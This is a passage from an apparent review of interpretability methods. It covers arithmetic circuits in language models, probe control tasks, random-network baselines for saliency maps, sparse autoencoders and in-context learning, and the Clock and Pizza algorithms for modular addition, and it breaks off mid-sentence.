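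They also tested the memorising mechanism by intervention. In that circuit, the second attention layer produces a single vector that should identify the chain. When they copied this vector from a run on a sequence from chain B into a run on a sequence from chain A, the network predicted the next state from B's table, which is causal evidence for the proposed mechanism.

A network that matches the two-point generalising predictor doesn't necessarily have an induction head. Gibson and colleagues trained a reduced version of the memorising circuit on many chains. This reduced network can't form an induction head, but it came close to the generalising predictor once the vector had about 100 dimensions, enough to hold all the transition probabilities among ten states. Full transformers behaved similarly when the researchers forced the second attention layer to attend uniformly.

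The experiments also complicate the explanation based on loss and complexity. 64 networks that differed only in their random seed split into two groups near the boundary at 94 chains. Some formed the generalising circuit early, and others had not formed it after 50,000 steps. A formula that depends only on N and D gives the same answer for every seed. Gibson and colleagues explain the split as a race in which the first circuit to begin predicting well suppresses the learning of the other. In support of this, slowing down the generalising circuit roughly doubled the number of chains at the boundary, and speeding up memorisation raised it tenfold. Wurgaft and colleagues did not fit their formula to Markov chains, so the two explanations have not been compared on the same data.

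### Heuristics or trigonometry in arithmetic

Language models' training data is too large and varied for anyone to write down the ideal predictors. For simple arithmetic, at least, the candidate strategies are familiar. A model could have memorised sums, learned a general procedure, or combined rules of thumb to produce answers.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argued that language models do arithmetic by rules of thumb. They studied four openly available models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". By patching activations between prompts, they found a circuit in which a few attention heads bring the numbers to the last position and the feed-forward layers there produce the answer. When they replaced all activations outside the circuit with their averages, the ratio of the correct answer's logit to the highest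 logit kept 96% of its original value. This does not mean that 96% of the answers were right, because an answer is wrong even when the correct logit is only slightly below the highest.

About 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough for most of this. Many responded to patterns a person can name. One fired when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others fired when the first number was even, or was in a certain range. Several rules together can pick out an answer that none of them gives alone. For instance, only 158, the right answer to the prompt above, satisfies "between 150 and 180", "between 140 and 165" and "ends in 8". Nikankin and colleagues called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" because the rules contribute independently and in no particular order.

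Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. They matched a neuron to a rule if the prompts that most activated it overlapped enough with the prompts that the rule covers. Switching off all the neurons of one type was a more informative test. This reduced accuracy on prompts that the rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and reduced accuracy on other prompts by less. Switching off neurons whose rules all applied to a given prompt also did much more damage than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not. These comparisons show that the labels predict which prompts depend on which neurons, but not that the labels are the best description. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the types by eye.

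Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a general procedure for three models, two of which, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, were the same. The third was Llama3.1-8B. They used sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, on which the models' accuracy ranged from 77% to 98%. In their account, the activation for a number a is a combination of a itself and its position on several circles:

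a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line together with circles makes a helix. On the circle with T = 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180. That is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. The circle with T = 2 shows whether the sum is odd or even in the same way, and the larger circle and the line give its approximate size.

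To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, they ran the model on a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's activation with the helix fitted to *a*, and measured the increase in the logit of the correct answer for *a*. With the best choice of layer, the helix raised this logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. For comparison, a general-purpose summary of the activation, using as many directions as the helix, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial in *a* by only 3.09. A helix fitted after shuffling the numbers had no causal effect. The helix was less successful on other tasks. For multiplication by 1.5, for instance, the general-purpose summary did better.

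The later part of the account is less secure. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b, and later layers convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

but they could not find this calculation in the network. Their evidence therefore identifies the form of the inputs and of the result better than the step between them, which is the step that would make the procedure trigonometric.

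The two accounts differ largely in how they describe the same neurons, although *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) presents them as opposing views. A neuron that fires for even numbers has a period of 2, so it is both a rule of thumb and a reading from one of the circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled GPT-J's important neurons as periodic functions of a, b and a + b. Replacing the neurons' real values with the fitted ones preserved about 75% of the performance.

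Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, supply a more direct link. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they found 28 neurons, 0.2% of the layer's total, that account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Setting these 28 to zero reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in that layer to zero reduced it only to 86%. The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron fires for particular combinations of inputs, so on its own it looks like a separate heuristic. But the neurons in a group add vectors in the same plane, and the total points to the sum's position on that group's circle. Together, they calculate the sum's remainder after division by the group's period.

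Feucht and colleagues also compared two general procedures for questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents months on a circle of twelve, so it might rotate around that circle, or it might add 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and convert 14 to February. They copied activations from month questions into runs on plain sums. If the model rotated around the circle, activations from questions with sums of 9 and 21 should carry the same information, since both lead to September. Instead, the model produced different numbers for them. It gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never named a month. Even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, the copied activation yielded the right sum 63% of the time, so many of the errors arise when the model converts the sum back to a month.

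*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites this circuit as an example of "a truly general and reliable algorithm", which seems too strong. The tested sums went no higher than 200, and the model answered only 82% of month questions correctly when the offset was twelve months or less. Feucht and colleagues also had to amplify positions on the circles tenfold to steer the output by changing them, which they take as a sign that later layers may use other information too.

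So the two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, though it remains unclear how general the model's method is. A procedure that adds angles should work for any pair of numbers that the model places correctly on the circles, whereas a collection of rules can miss some pairs. *Addition in Four Movements* cites a study by Yan and colleagues in which models failed when the researchers replaced digits with unfamiliar symbols. This is evidence against a procedure that works for any notation, but it does not favour rules over circles, because a model has no learned position on the circles for a symbol it has never seen used as a digit.

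The strategy may also vary between models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) examines models trained on addition from scratch. When the answer is a single token, a model can use several strategies, and its representation depends on the optimiser, the method that adjusts the weights during training. Circular representations appear when the answer spans several tokens and each output requires a sum modulo 1,000. Nikankin and colleagues also expect that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

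### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

Researchers can use new data to distinguish strategies that agree on familiar data, provided they know what each strategy predicts. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes one such test, the inductive bias probe, in which researchers give a trained model a small amount of data on a new task and see how it extrapolates. If the model relies on certain underlying laws, its extrapolations should follow them.

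In one experiment, a model learned to predict the paths of planets accurately. Newton's theory derives such paths from a force that weakens with the square of the distance, so the researchers tested whether the model's force predictions followed this law. The predictions did not follow it, and a search for a simple formula that fitted them returned a physically meaningless one.

Accurate orbit predictions are weak evidence that a model uses Newtonian mechanics. Planets move in near-perfect ellipses, so a procedure that fits an ellipse to past positions can predict later ones without computing any force. That procedure would generalise well across orbits but fail a test about forces. The model's failure on the force test is good evidence against Newtonian mechanics, but it doesn't show whether the model used ellipses, local extrapolation or something else. The model might also compute something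 like a force internally and not use it when the task changes. The failure matters in practice either way, because the paper finds that models that do better on the probe also do better after further training on tasks that depend on the same laws.

### Four candidates for tracking state

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied a task in which a language model must follow a set of objects through a series of rearrangements and give the final order. They described four candidate algorithms. For each, they worked out in advance what a probe for the current order should find at every layer.

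| Candidate | Layers needed for 8 rearrangements | What a probe should find |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential: apply one rearrangement per layer | 7 | The order becomes readable at one more position per layer |
| Parallel: combine all of them at once | A fixed number, whatever the length | The order becomes readable at every position together |
| Associative: combine neighbours, then pairs of neighbours, and so on | 3 | The number of readable positions doubles with each layer |
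| Parity-associative: find the parity first, then the rest by doubling | About 3 | As for associative, but the parity is readable everywhere early on |

The parity of a rearrangement is whether it takes an odd or an even number of swaps. Parity is easy to compute and rules out half of the possible final orders, so it works as a rule of thumb that narrows the search. Another algorithm then has to choose among the remaining orders.

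Li and colleagues also used patching. They changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, which changes the final answer, and then restored the original activations at the first few positions of one layer. If this brought back the original answer, the information about the first rearrangement had not yet moved beyond those positions. That information moves one position per layer in the sequential algorithm, while in the associative algorithm the distance doubles with each layer, so the researcher has to restore a rapidly growing number of positions to bring back the original answer.

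Networks of different sizes, architectures and prior training consistently learned one of the last two algorithms in the table. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation or of the fully parallel algorithm, even where the latter was possible in theory, as it is with three objects. Chance largely determined which of the two learned algorithms a given network used, though training first on a task that encouraged or discouraged the use of parity could make one more likely. Performance on long sequences sometimes differed considerably between the two. Networks seem to have trouble carrying out the second stage of the parity-associative algorithm robustly, so a strategy that starts with a helpful shortcut can generalise less well than one without it.

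Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for the parity-associative algorithm, so it is a useful example of what happens when the right candidate is missing. A researcher might have considered only the other three algorithms and patched a network that uses the parity-associative one. If the altered rearrangement has the same parity as the original, the parity information is unaffected, and the results look like those of the associative algorithm. If the parity differs, the results look more like those of the parallel algorithm, because every position already contains the wrong parity after a few layers. The researcher would therefore have reached one of two wrong conclusions, depending on the choice of prompts.

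Averaging over both kinds of prompt gives a two-step pattern that none of the three algorithms predicts, in which patching restores half of the effect in one region and all of it in another. A poor fit by every candidate is the clearest sign that the list of candidates is incomplete. Researchers can see this only if they check how well the best candidate fits, as well as whether it beats the others. The list may be incomplete even when a candidate fits well, because an algorithm that nobody has thought of could produce the same signatures.

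## Comparing with untrained and randomised networks

Researchers can compare a trained network with an untrained one without listing candidate algorithms. The untrained network has the same architecture and receives the same inputs, but its weights still have their random starting values, so it contains no learned mechanism. If a method gives the same result on both networks, the likelihood ratio is about 1, so the result is no evidence that training produced a mechanism.

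Comparing a trained network with an untrained or randomised one tests the analysis method as much as the network. A method that finds structure in a random network may be picking up structure in the data or the effects of the architecture, or it may be flexible enough to produce a plausible result from almost anything. To find out which, researchers randomise the network's weights, its inputs, the labels a probe has to learn, or part of the analysis tool.

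### Saliency maps and edge detectors

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this reasoning to image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map marks the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. Their simplest example is the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its sensitivity to its two inputs is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation, as it should. An edge detector outlines the objects in a photograph regardless of the classifier, but its output can look like a good explanation because the outlines fall on the objects.

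One test of attribution maps replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once, layer by layer, or in a single layer, and compares the maps before and after. A second test compares the trained network's maps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that in these tests the maps from some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, depended on neither the weights nor the training data. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight randomisation test to a new architecture and finds that the maps before and after look more alike by one correlation measure than by another.

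*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's result depends on the images used. If an image contains one object on a plain background, a map can highlight that object for both a trained network and a random one, because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper uses images with two objects, a shape and a digit, and trains one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps highlight whichever object determines the label, and they differ visibly from a random network's maps. Guided backpropagation passes this version of the test. A randomised control is therefore informative only on inputs where a correct explanation of the trained network would differ from the method's output for a random one.

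### Control tasks for probes

Probes have a similar problem. A probe that labels words as nouns or verbs may be reading grammatical information from the activations, or it may be recognising each word and recalling its usual label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could do by recall alone. They gave every distinct word one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. "Walk" might always count as an adverb, for instance. No grammatical knowledge helps with such labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang then defined

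selectivity = task accuracy − control accuracy

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the large probe can learn nearly any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most common way to restrain probes at the time, did not reliably help.

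Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes words easier to identify.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the measure because a control task gives each word the same label in every sentence, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. The best solution to a control task is therefore pure memorisation, so the control measures a probe's capacity to memorise words. It misses other capacities the probe might have, such as combining information about context.

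*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its method scored 74.5% on a control task, 19.8 points below its score on the real one. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the method was more selective than the others. One possible reason is that the control labels depend only on which word is present, and a trained network's activations also contain that information.

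*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels instead of how accurately it predicts them, which removes the need to tune the probe for selectivity. Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for part-of-speech tagging, and Barez and colleagues present selectivity as the baseline for probes.

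A control task keeps the trained network and changes the labels, so it can't show whether the network's training was necessary. To test this, researchers run the same probe on a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang regard the two controls as complementary, and cite a 2018 study by Zhang and Bowman in which limiting the probe's training examples helped distinguish trained networks from random ones. This makes sense if a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise a vocabulary.

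Kenneth Li and colleagues used a randomly initialised network as a control in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, then trained probes to read the state of each square from its activations. Non-linear probes made far fewer errors on the trained network than on the control. If the probes themselves had been working out the board from the list of moves, they should have done about as well on both networks, provided that the random network's activations preserved the moves. The gap is good evidence that training made the board state easier to read from the activations, but not that the network uses the board state to predict moves.

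### Do language models learn from prompts by gradient descent?

In one dispute, an untrained control changed the interpretation of a published result. Von Oswald and colleagues had conjectured from their regression experiments that large language models learn from prompts by something like gradient descent. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, claimed to find this in language models trained on ordinary text. In their account, a model that reads examples in its prompt behaves as if further training on those examples had changed its weights.

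Their theoretical argument starts from a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Gradient descent on examples xᵢ changes W by a sum of products, each combining an example with an error signal eᵢ. The updated layer then gives

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + Σ eᵢ(xᵢ · x)

The sum on the right has the form of linear attention, with the examples as keys and the error signals as values. Dai and colleagues read the equation from right to left, so that attention to the examples in a prompt acts like an update to a weight matrix. They call the values "meta-gradients".

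This algebra holds for any attention layer without a softmax, including one with random weights. It holds even if the values aren't error signals and the implied update doesn't reduce any error. It therefore can't show that a trained model has learned to do gradient descent, so the evidence for that claim has to come from the experiments.

Dai and colleagues used two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six text classification datasets. They gave each model up to 32 examples in its prompt. Separately, they fine-tuned it on the same examples and tested it without them in the prompt. To make the two procedures comparable, they fine-tuned only the matrices that produce attention keys and values, and took one training step per example in the order of the prompt.

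They first looked at questions that the models got wrong without examples but right after fine-tuning. With examples in the prompt, the models also answered over 85% of these correctly. This overlap is weaker evidence of equivalence between the two methods than it appears. On the sentiment dataset SST2, the smaller model's overlap was 92%, but with examples it answered 93% of all questions correctly, so it would probably have got most of these right whether or not the examples worked like fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on SST2 only from 70.5% to 73.9%, so the two methods can't be strictly equivalent.

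They also compared how the examples changed the output of each attention layer with how fine-tuning changed it. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The averages were 0.19 and 0.23 for the two models, while random changes scored almost exactly 0. Random changes are a very weak baseline here, because any two procedures that process the same examples with the same network may change its activations in somewhat similar directions.

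Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that in-context learning can't be equivalent to standard gradient descent because it depends on the order of the examples. Standard gradient descent averages the error over all the examples before each step, so their order can't affect the result. Language models, however, give different answers when the examples in a prompt change order.

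Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) reply in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that the objection doesn't apply if the model takes its steps one example at a time, as Dai and colleagues' did, because order then affects fine-tuning too. However, Shen and colleagues tested two such optimisers, SGD and Adam, on the language model LLaMa-7B with ten orderings of eight examples, and in-context learning was still considerably more sensitive to order. The argument from order therefore rules out in principle only the version of the claim in which each step uses all the examples at once. The evidence against other versions is a difference in how sensitive the two processes are to order.

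Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most probable next tokens. These matched more closely between two prompts with the same examples in different orders than between either prompt and a fine-tuned model. However, they fine-tuned for 200 passes through at most eight examples. Dai and colleagues made only one pass, so the mismatch is less directly relevant to their version.

Deutch and colleagues found a flaw in how the similarity scores were calculated. Dai and colleagues had rescaled every output vector to length 1 before subtracting one from another. Suppose the original vector z has length 1, and two unrelated random vectors r and r′, each with squared length 3 and at right angles to z, change it to z + r and z + r′. Both results have length 2, so rescaling halves them. Subtracting z then leaves (r − z)/2 and (r′ − z)/2. Both contain −z, which gives them a cosine of 1/4 even though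 r and r′ are unrelated. When Deutch and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 1.3-billion-parameter model without rescaling, the average similarity fell from 0.19 to 0.10. They made a similar correction to a second measure, which compares attention weights.

They then ran the comparison on networks with random weights, which can't learn from examples in a prompt. In one version, they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that encode each token) and the normalisation layers. The first three rows below give the scores averaged over the five datasets for which they report this control.

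| Network | Fine-tuning method | Similarity of changes in attention outputs | Similarity of changes in attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Ordinary | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Random | Ordinary | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Random, with trained embeddings | Ordinary | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Trained | Layer by layer | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Training makes no difference to the score for attention outputs, so the similarity that Dai and colleagues found on this measure isn't evidence of a learned procedure. For attention weights, the trained network's average is higher, mainly because of one dataset on which it scored 0.31 and the random network scored 0.05. Deutch and colleagues' summary that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones is therefore too strong for attention weights.

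The last row comes from Deutch and colleagues' attempt to repair the hypothesis. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers. In ordinary fine-tuning, the update to a layer also depends on all the later ones, because the error signal travels back from the output. They therefore designed a variant of gradient descent in which a layer's update does not depend on later layers. It converts each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token, computes that prediction's error, and uses it to update that layer alone.

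This variant resembled in-context learning more closely than ordinary fine-tuning did on every dataset except the news dataset AGNews, which the averages in the table leave out. But its scores are still low, and it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the original, uncorrected measure of attention weights (0.28 against 0.44). It also makes larger updates in some layers, which could affect the scores for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. The most useful addition to the table would be a random network with layer-by-layer updates. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement depends on the model's training.

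None of this contradicts the results on regression, because "gradient descent" means something different there. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction uses the gradient of a small linear function, whereas Dai and colleagues' claim concerns the gradient of the whole transformer, which is far more complicated. Shen and colleagues add that the regression networks were trained only on prompts full of examples, while language models acquire in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text. Evidence that regression networks perform the first kind of gradient descent therefore does little to show that language models perform the second.

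### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the networks that break activations down into a few directions from a large dictionary, are based on the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving each concept a direction and using only a few at a time. An encoder reads an activation vector and decides which entries of the dictionary are active, and how strongly. A decoder then adds up the corresponding directions to reconstruct the vector:

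activation ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The d's are the learned directions. The z's are called latents, and most of them are zero for any given input. A dictionary for activations with 2,304 dimensions might have 73,728 entries, of which about 160 are active at once.

There are too many latents to inspect by hand, so researchers automate the inspection with language models. One model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a description, such as "legal terms". A language model then uses the description to predict where else the latent will be active. Researchers count the latent as interpretable if the predictions are accurate.

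Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high scores depend on the network having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of each:

- the model at its original starting weights, before any training
- the trained model with every weight matrix redrawn at random, keeping the matrix's mean and variance
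- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- the trained model with its input vectors replaced by fresh random noise at every token, as a control that should fail

For the largest model, the interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control scored close to chance. Most standard measures of reconstruction showed the same pattern. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, and this gap narrowed as model size increased.

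The noise control keeps all the trained weights but fails because the word "dog" has a different vector each time it appears, so no latent can represent it. The random networks have no trained weights (apart from the embeddings in one version), but "dog" always enters them as the same vector. A consistent input for each token therefore matters more to these scores than anything the later layers have learned.

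Heap and colleagues give two possible explanations. Random layers may preserve sparse structure that is already in the data. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by any weight matrix gives a sum of new directions with the same coefficients, so an SAE could recover the same pattern of active latents. Random layers may also add sparsity. In toy experiments, a random two-layer network produced fairly sparse outputs even from Gaussian noise. Heap and colleagues found some support for both and did not decide between them.

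They did find that the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens separated trained from random networks. This entropy is 0 bits if the latent responds to a single token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. In the trained models, it rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features that don't depend on a particular word. It stayed low in the random networks, whose latents were easy to describe because many of them only detected one or two tokens.

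High entropy alone doesn't show abstraction, however. The noise control had high entropy at every layer because its latents responded to nothing consistent. A researcher would also need accurate descriptions of the high-entropy latents, and even then would know only that the latents respond to something broader than a word.

### Randomising the autoencoder instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether good scores show that an SAE has learned the right directions. They kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. In one baseline, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder was trained. In another, the encoder's weights were fixed at random values, and only the decoder and the activation thresholds were trained. In a third, called the "soft-frozen" decoder, each decoder direction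 could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

Korznikov and colleagues report that these baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. In the probing test, a classifier uses a single latent to detect a concept, such as the topic of a news story. The editing test uses latents to change one fact about a subject without changing others. For example, copying latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak.

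These figures combine the best results of different baselines. The results for one SAE design, BatchTopK, on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B show the differences:

| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

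No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The random decoder does well on probing but poorly on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across three layers of two models, the fully trained version was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20, so "match" overstates the result. But the gaps are small, given that the trained SAE's directions are supposed to correspond to the network's concepts. A reader who saw only a probing score of 0.69 would have no reason to suspect that the directions were random.

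The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that a given concept's direction lies within the permitted range of at least one decoder vector is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a vector can move far towards a concept without reaching it. For example, a vector made of 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction stays within the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with that direction, whereas two random vectors in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A stricter limit of 0.95 partly addresses this concern, because most of the performance remained even with much less freedom to learn. The editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

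They also tested SAEs on artificial data built from known directions. They generated each 100-dimensional vector by adding together about 20 directions from a list of 3,200, and configured each SAE for the correct number of directions, both in total and per vector. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions (BatchTopK found 3). The fourth, TopK, which allows exactly the same number of active latents for every input, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, every design explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

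This test is the clearest evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the directions that produced them. It also shows that this failure isn't inevitable, since one design, TopK, mostly avoided it in the simpler case. On real activations, TopK with frozen random parts again scored close to the fully trained version. This result doesn't support Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that TopK's success was an artefact of the artificial data. If the standard scores can't distinguish learned directions from random ones, similar scores can't show whether TopK found the right directions in a real network.

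### How the choice of control changes the answer

Heap and colleagues' experiment and Korznikov and colleagues' both end with similar scores, but they test different things. Heap and colleagues changed the network and let the SAE learn freely, which tests whether a good score requires a trained network. Korznikov and colleagues always used a trained network, so their baselines can't show that its activations lack meaningful structure. Even when the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn to respond to a concept such as the topic of a news story, so the SAE's accuracy on that concept may depend on the network having learned it.

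The comparison also depends on whether the random network keeps the trained embeddings. On Subj, one of the datasets Deutch and colleagues used, the similarity of attention outputs was 0.06 for both the trained network and the fully random one, but 0.20 for the random network with trained embeddings. On another dataset, CB, keeping the embeddings lowered the score from 0.04 to 0.01. A control with trained embeddings retains some of what the network learned, so it tests whether the later layers contribute anything beyond the embeddings. The answer can differ between datasets.

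The size of the random weights also affects the comparison. Heap and colleagues found that models with their original starting weights resembled the trained models less than models with redrawn weights did. They suggest this is because training changes the size of the weights, and the redrawn matrices keep the trained size. Some of the difference between a trained network and its own starting point may therefore come from the scale of the activations, which a researcher who used only the starting weights could mistake for learned structure.

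Random networks also combine and transform their inputs, so a method that reports this may be describing them correctly. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs might be faithfully interpreting this simple computation. They cite Zhong and Andreas, who found that transformers could learn to carry out algorithms when only their embeddings were trained and every other weight stayed random. Random layers can therefore supply operations that a trained part of the network uses. If a method gives the same result on a random network as on a trained one, the finding doesn't depend on training, but it may still be true.

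Other studies did find a gap between trained and random networks. According to Heap and colleagues, whose own results for small models agree, Bricken and colleagues (2023) could easily tell trained from random one-layer transformers by their interpretability scores. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing transformer than from a random one. Heap and colleagues attribute the chess result to the data. Many concepts in language correspond to rare words, which a random network passes along intact, while a concept such as a knight fork depends on the arrangement of several pieces and need not be rare. If so, random controls are most likely to match trained networks on features visible in individual tokens, and the match is weak evidence about features that a network has to compute.

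Random controls are useful for other methods too. Some random networks can pass interchange intervention tests, and researchers searching for circuits compare a proposed circuit with randomly chosen ones. With all of these methods, a random control that scores as well as the network or circuit being tested removes a piece of evidence for a mechanism, but is not evidence against it. The trained Pythia models may well contain abstract features that the standard scores did not distinguish from single-word detectors, and the rise in entropy across their layers suggests that they do.

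## Comparing networks trained on the same task: modular addition

To find out whether networks trained on the same task learn the same mechanism, researchers train many networks and examine each one. A comparison with an untrained network can't show this. Modular addition has become the standard task for comparing trained networks. Given a and b, the network has to output the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number p. On a clock face p is 12, so 10 + 3 makes 1.

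Addition modulo p has only p² possible input pairs, so researchers can test a network on all of them. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) recounts that Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 30% of the pairs, and it eventually answered the other 70% perfectly. Such networks first memorise their training pairs and generalise only much later, a delay known as grokking.

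### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues concluded that their network adds angles. The procedure is now usually called the Clock, the name it has in Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), *The Clock and the Pizza*. As in Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of GPT-J, each number a has a position on a circle, (cos wa, sin wa). Here w is 2πk/p, and the whole number k is the frequency. Going from one number to the next means moving k places around a circle of p evenly spaced places. An ordinary clock has p = 12 and k = 1. The network then adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates, using the identity that Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected in GPT-J and its counterpart for the sine:

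cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

To score a candidate answer c, it multiplies these two values by c's own coordinates and adds the results:

logit for c = cos(w(a + b)) cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) sin wc = cos(w(a + b − c))

The Clock formula gives its largest logit when c is the right answer, but at a single frequency the margin is tiny. With p = 59 and k = 17, adding 7 to a number moves it 119 places around the circle, or two full turns plus one place. The wrong answer c + 7 gets a logit of 0.994, compared with 1 for the right answer c. A network can widen the margin by adding up logits from several circles. Zhong and colleagues found the frequencies 3, 17 and 44 in one of their networks. With all three, the Clock formula gives the right answer 3 and c + 7 only 0.56. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering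 a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* warns that talk of "the" addition circuit hides these parallel computations, each of which is ambiguous on its own.

### Averaging instead of multiplying

The Clock algorithm requires multiplying a's coordinates by b's. Attention can do this because it multiplies the information it moves by weights that also depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues trained one transformer with ordinary attention and another with constant attention, which could only add the two vectors together. Both learned to add modulo 59 perfectly, so the second network must have used a method that doesn't need those products.

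Zhong and colleagues call its procedure the Pizza. It begins with the same circles, but then averages the two vectors:

average = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The average's direction is set by half the required angle, and its length depends on a − b. On a 12-hour dial, 2 + 4 and 8 + 10 both make 6. The first pair's average lies at 90 degrees and the second pair's at 270. The averages of all pairs that make 6 lie on the line through these two points, and every other answer has its own line. The regions around these lines look like pairs of opposite pizza slices.

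Doubling the angle brings the two ends of a line together, since 90 and 270 degrees both become 180, the position of 6. The feed-forward layer can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. At 30 degrees, for example, the first is 0.37 and the second 0.5. Absolute values are easy for a network that uses the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero: adding ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) gives |x|. The final logit is

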